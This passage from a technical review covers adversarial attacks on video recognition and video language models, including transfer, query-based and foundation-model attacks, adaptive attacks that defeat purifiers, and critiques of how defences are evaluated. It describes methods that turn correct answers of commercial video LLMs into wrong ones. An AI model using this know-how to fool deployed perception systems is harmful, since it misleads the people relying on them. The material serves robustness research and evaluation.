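| VGG-16 | 21.78% | 43.56% | 59.00% | 39.00% |
| SqueezeNet | 23.76% | 43.56% | 55.50% | 37.75% |
| AlexNet | 28.71% | 50.49% | 59.75% | 44.00% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.38% | 71.28% | 87.25% | 56.25% |
| All four together | 52.47% | 71.28% | 85.75% | 65.00% |

Within each column, the target, the videos and the budget are the same. On UCF101, TPN-101 looks fairly robust if the surrogate is VGG-16 and quite vulnerable if it is ResNet-101. Wei and colleagues attribute ResNet-101's success to the similarity between its features and those of the video networks, which are built around a 3D version of ResNet. Using all four surrogates together gave the best average over six video networks (65.68% on UCF101 and 77.88% on Kinetics-400), but they did slightly worse than ResNet-101 alone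 against TPN-101.

Wei and colleagues also raised these rates by choosing the step size, number of steps and layers that worked best against the Kinetics-400 video networks, which an attacker with no access to those networks could not do. Even so, the transferred attacks succeeded much less often than a white-box attack. In *VideoPure*, PGD at only 4/255 fooled a non-local network on 95% of Kinetics-400 videos, although the two papers may not have used identical networks.

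### Estimating the gradient with queries

A query attack can estimate a slope without backpropagation. If u is a direction in which to change the clip and σ is a small number, then

$$\text{slope along } u \;\approx\; \frac{L(X+\sigma u)-L(X-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}$$

Measuring the slope for one value takes two queries, so measuring it separately for every value in a clip of 32 colour frames at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 9.6 million queries for a single PGD step.

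Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, reduced this cost with an attack called V-BAD. The target returns only its top label and that label's probability. Each PGD step works as follows:

1. Three image classifiers produce a rough pattern of +1s and −1s for every frame.
2. The attack divides each frame's pattern into 64 patches, which gives 2,048 patches for a 32-frame clip.
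3. It draws 24 random sets of patch weights and queries the target with each set added to the clip and then subtracted from it. From these 48 answers, it estimates how the loss depends on each patch's weight.
4. It multiplies each patch by its estimated weight, takes the sign of the result, and makes an ordinary PGD update with projection.

V-BAD combines transfer with queries. Since its update uses only signs, V-BAD queries the target model to determine whether to keep or reverse the image models' pattern in each patch.

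A targeted attack starts from a video that belongs to the wrong class y\* instead of from the original video, because the target model returns the probability of y\* only when y\* is its top label. The attack gradually moves this video towards the original, keeping y\* as the top label, until every pixel value differs from the original by no more than the budget.

Jiang and colleagues attacked I3D and a recurrent model, CNN+LSTM, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale (12.75/255) and a limit of 300,000 queries per video. They averaged the number of queries over successful attacks only.

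| Target | Dataset | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | UCF101 | 100% | 3,642 | 98.0% | 60,687 |
| I3D | HMDB51 | 100% | 1,152 | 96.8% | 34,260 |
| I3D | Kinetics-400 | 100% | 1,012 | 100% | 54,528 |
| CNN+LSTM | UCF101 | 100% | 784 | 93.1% | 84,294 |
| CNN+LSTM | HMDB51 | 100% | 197 | 98.0% | 44,944 |
| CNN+LSTM | Kinetics-400 | 100% | 293 | 97.0% | 70,897 |

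At 48 queries per step, 784 queries allow about 16 PGD steps. The attack succeeded this quickly even though its gradient estimates were very poor, with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of only 0.0047. If such a crude search can fool a model, the model has little robustness at this budget.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, as with transfer. A variant of V-BAD that estimated a weight for every pixel, without help from image models, succeeded in 60.4% of targeted attacks on CNN+LSTM with UCF101 videos. V-BAD succeeded in 93.1% with the same budget and query limit. Many of the variant's failures therefore came from an inefficient search.

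### Video foundation models

Video foundation models are large networks, trained on broad video data, that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Many are public, so an attacker can download one and use it as a surrogate for the systems built on it. *From Pretrain to Pain*, from November 2025, tests this with an attack called TVA, in which the attacker doesn't know the target's task or training data and doesn't query the target.

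TVA pushes the encoder's features for the perturbed video away from those for the clean video. It adds the temporal consistency loss described earlier and a contrastive loss, which compares each clean frame's features with those of all the perturbed frames, and vice versa. The paper tests the attack on 24 tasks: temporal action detection, 20 question-answering tasks from the MVBench benchmark, and three from SEEDBench.

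In temporal action detection, a model labels each action in a long video and marks when it starts and ends. The score is mAP, as in object detection, except that intersection over union compares time intervals instead of boxes. The table gives results for two detectors built on VideoMAE, a public encoder that also served as the surrogate. TriDet uses VideoMAE unchanged, while AdaTAD's developers trained it further for the task. All attacks had a budget of 8/255.

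| Attack | TriDet, THUMOS14 | AdaTAD, THUMOS14 | AdaTAD, Charades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.85% | 53.17% | 36.05% |
| BSR | 46.99% | 52.50% | 31.56% |
| I-FGSM | 6.94% | 21.08% | 10.10% |
| MI-FGSM | 6.77% | 19.18% | 10.06% |
| FTM | 3.40% | 14.17% | 8.82% |
| TVA with I-FGSM | 0.63% | 10.68% | 8.18% |
| TVA with MI-FGSM | 0.44% | 4.07% | 6.25% |
| TVA with FTM | 0.40% | 3.05% | 5.71% |

In the main result, TVA combined with FTM lowers AdaTAD's mAP on THUMOS14 from 53.17% to 3.05%, while FTM alone, the best earlier attack, lowers it to 14.17%. (The paper calls this a fall in accuracy, but the figures are mAP.) The comparison therefore measures what TVA's losses add to FTM. They add a similar amount to I-FGSM and more to MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM with momentum. The gains on Charades are much smaller. In a repeat with three random seeds on part of THUMOS14, AdaTAD averaged 3.62% under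 TVA with FTM and 11.82% under FTM alone, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The baselines received the same budget, but each attack took only four steps of 2/255, just enough to reach the edge of that budget. Such a short search could have weakened some methods more than others. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the input to make perturbations transfer better, lowered AdaTAD's score by less than one point. An evaluator who tried only BSR might have concluded that AdaTAD was robust at 8/255.

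Every attack in the table left TriDet with a lower mAP than AdaTAD on THUMOS14. The attacker has exact gradients through TriDet's encoder and lacks only the part that turns features into detections, so this is close to a white-box attack. AdaTAD trains the encoder further, so the public version matches it less closely. However, this change offered little protection against TVA.

Altering the video before detection, with transformations such as dropping frames and smoothing, helped more. AdaTAD then kept an mAP of 24.7% under TVA. Averaging the attack over these transformations reduced the mAP to 18.9%.

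### Video language models

*From Pretrain to Pain* also attacks video language models through their public encoders, again at 8/255 but with 20 steps. On MVBench, its attack, TVA, turned 42.10% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 29.52% for the best baseline, I-FGSM. On LLaVA-NeXT, TVA reached 52.75%, only slightly above MI-FGSM's 51.51%.

Perturbations from the public encoder SigLIP, with a budget of 16/255, also changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's on an action recognition task. The paper does not compare these perturbations with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed without a deliberate attack.

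A June 2025 benchmark seems more reassuring. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, and some did at least as well on perturbed videos as on clean ones. The table gives accuracy for several of them on multiple-choice questions about 100 MVBench videos.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
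| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52% | 54% |
| LiveCC-7B | 65% | 66% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 63% | 63% |
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 50% |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 41% | 33% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that Claude 4 Sonnet "exhibits strong robustness" and suggest that its developers may have used adversarial training, but their test cannot support that conclusion. It used MI-CWA, an algorithm for transfer attacks with several surrogates, with a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 1/255. The description of the test doesn't name the surrogates or give the number of steps, so readers cannot judge how closely the surrogates matched any of the targets. The attack also changed only selected keyframes, while the models could take up to 64 frames per video, so many of the frames they received may have been clean.

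Random noise lowered the same commercial models' accuracy far more. In another of the benchmark's tests, on 200 MVBench videos, noise reduced Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 44.5% to 30.4%. GPT-4o lost 26.2 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 41.9. The comparison is imperfect because the videos were different and some of the noise turned pixels fully black or white, a change far larger than 16/255. Still, Claude 4 Sonnet's drop suggests that it does not cope well with altered pixels in general. A more likely explanation for its two-point gain is that the perturbations did not transfer.

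The differences are also small for a sample of 100 videos. Claude 4 Sonnet gave two more correct answers, and GPT-4o gave five fewer. Even if GPT-4o changed no other answers, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16. mPLUG-Owl3-7B lost seven points on the multiple-choice questions but gained one point when describing the videos.

The benchmark's robustness score is also flawed because it averages the falls in accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), so a model that was nearly always wrong before the attack can score well. Video-ChatGPT-7B answered one question in 100 correctly with or without the attack, but its precision happened to rise from 15% to 33% under attack, which gave it the best score in the published results.

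### What a white-box attack adds

White-box PGD computes gradients through the target itself, so its failures can't be due to a poor match between a surrogate model and the target. Eighteen of the 23 models in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power could attack them this way. Only Anthropic could attack Claude 4 Sonnet this way. A white-box attack could still fail because of a poor search or misleading gradients, and one sign of this is a transfer attack that does better than white-box PGD.

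The value of a white-box test depends on the results of earlier transfer attacks. A white-box attacker could reuse TVA's perturbations, so AdaTAD's mAP on THUMOS14 under the worst perturbations at 8/255 is at most 3.05%. A white-box attack at that budget could lower it by only about three more points. Testing at 1/255 or 2/255 would be more useful, because it could show where the detector begins to fail. For LiveCC-7B, whose accuracy rose by one point in the benchmark, a white-box test could completely change the conclusion even at 8/255.

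Transfer and query attacks still test more directly what an attacker can do without the model's gradients. If white-box PGD fools a model but transfer attacks fail, the model has a weakness that those transfer attacks could not exploit, though attacks built on a better-matched surrogate might.

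## Measuring the robustness of defended models

The measured robust accuracy of a defended model can differ by tens of percentage points between a weak attack and a strong one. A high robust accuracy may therefore mean that the defence is good or that the attack was weak.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a model to perturbed clips. With θ for the model's weights, the objective is

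$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which the training program approximates with PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed clips. For each batch, the program first holds the weights fixed and computes the perturbations, then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights. It cannot reuse old perturbations for long, because it computed them for an earlier version of the model.

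Training with M steps of PGD takes M + 1 forward and backward passes per batch instead of one. With five-step PGD, training on UCF101 for 40 epochs therefore takes about 2.3 million passes instead of about 380,000, each over a whole clip.

### Two results for the same network

Lo and Patel used adversarial training on 3D ResNeXt-101 and report a robust accuracy of 49.0% on UCF101 with a budget of 4/255. Kinfu and Vidal also used adversarial training and report 40.5% with the same architecture, dataset and budget.

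| | Lo and Patel | Kinfu and Vidal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, undefended | 89.0% | 92.3% |
| Clean accuracy, defended | 78.6% | 70.1% |
| Robust accuracy, defended | 49.0% | 40.5% |
| PGD steps in the test | 5 | Not given |
| Step size in the test | Not given | 1/255 |
| Step size in training | Not given | 4/255 |
| Pre-training | Weights from a 2018 study | Kinetics-700 |
| Input | 40 frames of 112 × 112 pixels | Not given |

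These figures do not show which network is more robust. Kinfu and Vidal tuned their step size for a high loss, and they criticise the earlier paper for testing only weak attacks. The 49.0% comes from an attack of only five steps, and a longer one might well lower it. Lo and Patel varied the number of steps for some of their other models, but not for this one.

However, the attack may not explain any of the 8.5-percentage-point difference in robust accuracy between the two defended networks, because their accuracy on clean videos also differs by 8.5 points. The pre-training or the training settings could have produced both gaps. Separating the causes would require running both attacks on both networks with the same clips.

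### Training on the strongest attacks

Under the min-max objective, a stronger attack in training should give a more robust model. Kinfu and Vidal tested this by training the same network with different budgets and step sizes. They then attacked every version with their tuned step size, which is 1.8/255 for a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of each version, with budgets and step sizes in units of 1/255.

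| Training budget | Training step | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 (tuned) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.22% |
| 8 | 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| 12 | 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |

Training with a step as large as the whole budget gave 23.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. Training with the tuned step gave only 13.9%, even though that network was tested with the same step size it was trained with.

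This is probably because the network, with a clean accuracy of 28.8%, had not learned to recognise most actions in the first place. It kept 48% of its correct answers at 8/255, whereas the network trained with the larger step kept 36%. The result therefore looks more like a breakdown in training than evidence that strong attacks are generally bad for training. A different learning rate or a gentler start might have prevented the breakdown.

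Kinfu and Vidal also conclude, with little support from their figures, that models are more robust when trained with a smaller budget than the one used in the test. In the test at 8/255, the network trained at 8/255 with the large step beat the one trained at 4/255 by 3.4 points. At 12/255, the networks trained at 8/255 and 12/255 scored 13.6% and 13.5%, a difference of about four videos out of 3,783. At 15/255, the network trained at 12/255 did best.

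Another experiment fits the idea that strong attacks are harmful early in training. Kinfu and Vidal trained one network while raising the attack budget from 0 to 12/255 and another while lowering it from 12/255 to 0. They trained a third with randomly drawn budgets, favouring those at which the network currently had the highest loss.

| Training budget | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
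| Rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.61% | 5.40% |
| Random, weighted by loss | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |

The falling schedule did 13 points worse than the rising schedule even on clean videos, although it ended with them. The rising schedule gave higher robust accuracy than any fixed budget in the previous table, at every budget tested.

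### A faster method

*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by taking a single PGD step per perturbation. A known problem with single-step training is that the model may learn to resist one-step attacks but stay vulnerable to attacks with more steps. The paper's method, VFAT-WS, is meant to prevent this by also altering the training clips.

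The method blurs each frame to separate its coarse content from its fine detail. It then shifts the detail by several frames and adds it back, so that it no longer matches the coarse content. A stronger version shifts the detail further and mixes in detail from other videos. The method is meant to make the model rely less on fine detail, where the paper argues that adversarial noise is concentrated.

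The training program perturbs both versions with one PGD step from a random start and minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda\,(L_{\text{weak}} + \mu\,L_{\text{strong}}) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}}$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the weakly altered clips, both with and without the perturbation. L_weak measures how much the perturbation changes the model's predicted probabilities for a weakly altered clip. L_strong compares the predictions for the perturbed, strongly altered version of a clip with those for the unperturbed, weakly altered version. L_weak and L_strong both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The weights λ and μ are both 0.8.

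Wang and colleagues trained all their defended models with a budget of 8/255 and tested them at 10/255 to 16/255. The table gives results for 3D ResNet-18 on UCF101. OUD adds a network that restores the video. "Adaptive" is the paper's version of Kinfu and Vidal's training with variable budgets.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 10 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 | PGD, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 16 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
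| Ordinary | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% | Not given |
| PGD | 42.5% | 30.4% | 24.5% | 39.8% | 38.2% | 102 |
| OUD | 42.4% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 229 |
| Adaptive | 41.1% | 32.1% | 26.2% | 38.8% | 36.3% | 130 |
| VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 42.4% | 41.0% | 40 |

VFAT-WS did best among the defended networks in every column of results and was about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary PGD training. The paper's headline figure of a 490% speed increase comes from a comparison with OUD, the slowest method, on a similar network. On Video Swin Transformer, VFAT-WS kept 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 22.1% for PGD training.

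The AutoAttack figures are much more informative than the PGD figures. For the PGD-trained network, raising the budget from 10/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only 1.5 points, while AutoAttack found errors on many more videos. The paper does not give the number of PGD steps, so the PGD search may have been too short.

Some of the PGD results cannot be robust accuracies. On HMDB51, the 3D ResNet-18 with PGD training classified 15.7% of clean videos correctly, but 26.4% of videos under PGD at 10/255. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget and a video that the model gets wrong when clean therefore counts as a failure. One possible explanation is that PGD computes each perturbation from the true label, and a network trained on such perturbations may learn to detect traces of the label in them. Another is that the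 clean and attacked tests differed in something besides the attack. The AutoAttack result of 11.8% is below the clean accuracy, so it could be a robust accuracy.

The paper also tests nine other attacks, including one-frame-at-a-time saliency, masked PGD and border attacks. On the same UCF101 network, VFAT-WS averaged 36.6% accuracy under them, compared with 32.6% for PGD training. Its lowest accuracy was 28.8%, under a border attack.

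None of these figures can be compared with the 49.0% or 40.5% for 3D ResNeXt-101, because the budgets are larger and the undefended 3D ResNet-18 recognised only half of the clean videos. Wang and colleagues also seem to have tested on 910 videos instead of the usual 3,783, since nearly all the UCF101 percentages in the main comparison correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 910.

### Misleading gradients

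Other defences leave the classifier f unchanged and alter the video before classification. Researchers call this purification when the aim is to remove the perturbation. If P is the alteration, the defended model is f(P(X)), and by the chain rule the gradient that PGD needs is

$$\nabla_X L\big(f(P(X)),\,y\big) = J_P(X)^{\top}\;\nabla_Z L\big(f(Z),\,y\big)\Big|_{Z=P(X)}$$

where J_P contains the derivative of every output value of P with respect to every input value. PGD can fail because this gradient is zero, random or too inaccurate to use, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. The usual name for such gradients is obfuscated or masked gradients. An attacker who ignores P altogether and uses the gradient of f alone has a different problem, since the perturbation then suits a model that nobody is using.

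If P is an ordinary neural network, the remedy is to treat P and f as one model and backpropagate through both. This is the most direct kind of adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 10, and the classifier errs if the rounded value is 110 or more. A pixel with the value 101 rounds to 100, and changing it very slightly doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces it with a differentiable function g on the backward pass. For purifiers, as Jiang and colleagues explain, attackers often choose g(x) = x, because the purified video should look much like the original. In the example, the gradient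 of the loss is then positive, so PGD increases the pixel's value. With a step size of 3/255, the pixel moves to 104, which still rounds to 100, and then to 107, which rounds to 110, so the attack succeeds with a total change of 6/255.

BPDA with g(x) = x works only if changing the purifier's input changes its output in roughly the same way. If a purifier lowered an output pixel whenever the attacker raised the matching input pixel, the approximate gradient would have the wrong sign and each step would help the defender. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

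A randomised defence changes the gradient from one run to the next. Attacks handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, as described earlier for random frame sampling. Jiang and colleagues used 20 draws per step.

Some purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data through a long series of small denoising steps. Backpropagating through all of these steps can exhaust memory. DiffAttack saves memory by computing the gradient one segment at a time, which takes longer. It also adds a loss on the intermediate results, because a gradient that passes through so many steps can shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably.

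### A purifier that nobody attacked

Kinfu and Vidal built a purifier called 3D APE-GAN. Its generator is trained to reconstruct a clean video from a perturbed one, while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real clean videos. The generator's training favors outputs that have a small pixel error and that the discriminator classifies as real. At test time, the generator's output goes to the undefended classifier. In a variant called generative adversarial training (GAT), they trained the generator and the classifier together.

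| Defence | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rising budget | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| 3D APE-GAN | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| GAT | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 51.3% |

3D APE-GAN had a large advantage in the comparison at 8/255, where it appears to be twice as robust as the best adversarially trained network. Kinfu and Vidal note that the generator was a pre-processing step and that they did not attack it, so the 59.8% is the accuracy against an attacker who knows the classifier but is unaware of the generator. The adversarially trained network faced an attacker with gradients through the entire model.

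The missing test needs no special technique, because the generator is a neural network and gradients can pass through it. Kinfu and Vidal already define the right attack in their training objective, as the perturbation that maximises the classifier's loss on the generator's output. If they had also used it in the test, the accuracy could have been anywhere from 59.8% down to almost zero. Without the purifier, the classifier's accuracy at 8/255 is only 2.38%.

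Another of the paper's results has the same flaw as the HMDB51 figures above, because most of the attacks raised accuracy and so did not measure robustness. On 100 videos, a version of GAT trained on several types of attack classified 79.3% correctly without an attack and between 81.9% and 86.6% under four of the five attacks tested.

### Temporal shuffling

Changing the order of the frames is a simpler defence, and it needs no training. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first observed that many classifiers hardly need motion. They took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four networks all classified correctly, and replaced all the frames in each clip with copies of one frame. The networks still classified 62% to 69% of these frozen clips correctly, presumably because a horse or a tattoo machine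 is enough to identify the action.

Perturbations, by contrast, depend strongly on their position in the clip. I-FGSM with a budget of 4/255 and 30 steps reduced I3D's accuracy to 0.3%. When Hwang and colleagues froze the attacked clips in the same way, accuracy rose to 61.1%. Each copied frame still carried its perturbation, but only one copy was in the position that perturbation was made for.

The defence builds a new clip from short runs of frames, each copied from a randomly chosen place near its original position. For I3D, each run is four frames long and starts up to three frames before or after its original position. The classifier labels ten such clips, and the system combines the predictions. The table gives accuracy with the defence in place. In the last column, the attacker used EOT over random shuffles.

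| Network | Clean | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

The attack with expectation over transformation (EOT) removed almost all of the apparent robustness from frame shuffling. Shuffling only reorders frames, so the attacker can map each frame's gradient back to its original position and find a perturbation that works in most orders.

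Hwang and colleagues point out that their defence works better against some video attacks. With EOT, I3D kept 96.9% accuracy under the one-frame attack and 59.2% under flickering. However, an attacker who can perturb every frame has no reason to choose either attack. The one-frame attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, so the clip-wide perturbations that reduced accuracy to 0.6% at 4/255 would also have been within that limit.

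An even simpler attack adds the same perturbation to every frame, so shuffling the frames cannot misalign it. In another of the paper's experiments, this attack reduced the undefended I3D's accuracy to 17.9% at 4/255. Hwang and colleagues did not test it against the defence, but it would probably reduce accuracy far more than the ordinary I-FGSM attack does, without using EOT.

Jiang and colleagues later tested temporal shuffling on other networks. On a non-local network with UCF101 videos, accuracy was 84.1% under ordinary PGD, 12.87% under PGD with BPDA and 5.9% once they added EOT. Temporal translation (TT), an attack that combines gradients from copies of the video with rearranged frames, lowered accuracy to 12.9% without using any information about the defence. TT was designed for another purpose, but it makes perturbations less dependent on their position.

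### VideoPure

Jiang and colleagues propose a purifier of their own, VideoPure, which uses a public diffusion model for video. It works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the video into a smaller representation.
2. The diffusion model adds noise in six steps. The noise is not random, because the model predicts it from the video. The prediction for the first frame serves for all frames.
3. The model removes the noise again, and each step gives an estimate of the clean video.
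4. An optimisation changes each estimate to move it away from the input, which may contain a perturbation, while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion.
5. The classifier labels all seven estimates, and the most common label wins.

The table gives the accuracy of the defended networks at 4/255, on about 100 videos per dataset. NL is the non-local network. PGD and TT without BPDA use gradients of the classifier alone. The other attacks also account for the purifier.

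| Network and dataset | Clean | PGD | PGD, BPDA | TT | TT, BPDA | EOT, BPDA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL, UCF101 | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% | 80.2% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| SlowFast, UCF101 | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 68.3% | 85.1% | 91.0% | 63.4% |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 91% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 61.0% | 73.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 66.0% | 82.0% | 93.0% | 71.0% |

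An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who does not, but in all four rows the defended model was more accurate against PGD with BPDA than against PGD alone. In the first row, its accuracy under this adaptive attack was 100%, compared with 96% on clean videos, so it correctly classified the attacked versions of the four videos it had misclassified without an attack.

The most likely explanation is that BPDA's approximation fails for this purifier. The approximation relies on the purified video following the input, but VideoPure's optimisation is designed to move it away from the input. The paper's test of the separate components supports this explanation. Without the optimisation, accuracy under PGD with BPDA was 69.3%. Adding only the part that pushes the estimates away from the input raised this accuracy to 100%, while accuracy on clean videos fell from 97% to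 96%.

Other results also suggest that the gradients were unhelpful. When Jiang and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 and then to 16/255, accuracy under PGD with BPDA stayed at 100%, while accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 94.1% to 85.1% and then to 73.3%. They report that the loss barely rises during the adaptive attack and attribute VideoPure's robustness to this. But the loss would also barely rise if the attack were stepping in useless directions.

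DiffAttack, which computes the gradient more accurately, gave lower accuracy than PGD with BPDA in every row. For SlowFast on UCF101, it lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 63.4%. This confirms that the accuracies measured with BPDA are too high. The EOT test adds little information because VideoPure has no randomness to average over.

VideoPure's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3%, compared with 26.7% for the earlier diffusion purifier DiffPure and 3.3% for temporal shuffling. Jiang and colleagues combined AutoAttack with BPDA, so the same poor approximation may have weakened the attack. They tested only 30 videos, since one component of the attack took 10.3 hours on a single video. The 73.3% is therefore 22 videos, and accuracy on a larger sample could easily be ten points higher or lower.

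The paper ranks defences by their average accuracy over six attacks, which is 85.9% for VideoPure in the first row of the table. A real attacker would use the attack that works best, so the lowest accuracy is more relevant. In the first row it is 55.4%, from TT without BPDA. Counting a video as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds could give an even lower figure. VideoPure's lowest accuracy is higher than that of DiffPure with random noise in all four rows (39.6% for DiffPure in the first). But the attacks seem to have been unusually ineffective against VideoPure, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

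A better test would backpropagate through the purifier and replace the voting with an average of the seven losses, since a vote count has no useful gradient. It would also include a gradient-free attack.

### MultiBN and its sanity checks

Adversarial training against one attack may give little protection against others. Lo and Patel's PGD-trained network was 49.0% accurate under PGD, but only 5.0% accurate when the attacker could freely change a 30 × 30 rectangle in each frame, and 0.6% accurate when it was a border ten pixels wide. Lo and Patel designed their defence, MultiBN, to resist several kinds of attack at once.

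MultiBN is named after batch normalisation, an operation that rescales a network's internal features using averages learned in training. Clean and perturbed videos produce different averages, so one set of them suits neither well. MultiBN therefore has three sets, or branches: one for clean videos, one for PGD-like noise and one for rectangles and borders. A smaller network, the selector, examines the video and gives each branch a weight ρ_k. The features that pass to the next layer are

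$$\hat{z} = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\rho_k\,z_k$$

where z_k are the features rescaled by branch k. All other weights are common to the three branches.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

The last column is the share of videos that the network classified correctly when clean and under all four attacks. MultiBN loses a few points of accuracy on clean videos and under PGD, but raises this share from 0.3% to 34.8%. Its training included the PGD and rectangle attacks but not the other two.

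Lo and Patel report four sanity checks that they say "confirm" that the robustness is not due to misleading gradients. Attacks with several steps were stronger than attacks with one. White-box attacks were stronger than black-box attacks, with accuracy at 44.6% under white-box PGD and 73.6% under black-box PGD. Larger budgets lowered accuracy, and the unlimited attack mentioned earlier lowered it to zero.

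Such checks can expose a bad evaluation, as with VideoPure's BPDA results, which fail the budget check. But an attack can pass all four checks and still miss many adversarial examples, because more steps and a larger budget would help even if its gradients were only partly useful. The black-box comparison was also easy to pass, because the perturbations came from an undefended network of a different design, which is probably a poor surrogate for an adversarially trained one.

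Lo and Patel also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which tries to fool the classifier and the selector together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(X+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L\big(h(X+\delta),\,y_{\text{type}}\big)$$

Here h is the selector and y_type is the true type of the input, such as PGD noise. The adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one. Accuracy rose under all four types of attack as λ moved away from zero, and the paper concludes that the adaptive attack "fails to break MultiBN."

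The result shows only that this extra term does not help. With λ = 0, the adaptive attack is the ordinary attack, so a full search over λ could not do worse than the ordinary attack. The ordinary attack already backpropagates through the selector and can change the selector's choice whenever this raises the classifier's loss. The extra term rewards fooling the selector even when this does not help change the label. Because PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, that reward can reverse the direction in which a pixel moves.

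The paper's tests of the separate branches suggest that an attack would be more effective if the selector chose the clean branch. When Lo and Patel computed PGD noise through one branch and sent the video through the same branch, accuracy was 46.4% for the noise branch and 21.3% for the clean branch. However, noise computed for one branch often works badly in another. With noise computed for the clean branch, accuracy was 72.6% when the video went through the noise branch. An attack that changes the selector's choice partway through may therefore waste its earlier steps, which could be why the extra term weakened the attack.

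A stronger attack might compute the perturbation through the clean branch from the start and use the selector's loss to make the selector choose "clean" rather than any wrong type. If this worked on every video, accuracy under PGD could fall from 44.6% to about 21%. It might not work, because the selector's training included PGD noise and the attacker would have to achieve both goals with a perturbation of at most 4/255. Lo and Patel did not try it, so 44.6% is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under PGD.

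## Reporting robust accuracy

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test videos that it classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Accuracy under a PGD attack, such as the 44.6% that Lo and Patel report for MultiBN, is an upper bound on this value.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation can change the label of a particular video. Proof methods miss many videos that are in fact robust, so the share of test videos with a certified correct label is a lower bound:

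$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If a method certified 20% of the test videos and PGD left 45% of them correct, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. Without certificates, the only guaranteed lower bound would be zero.

### Certificates for video models

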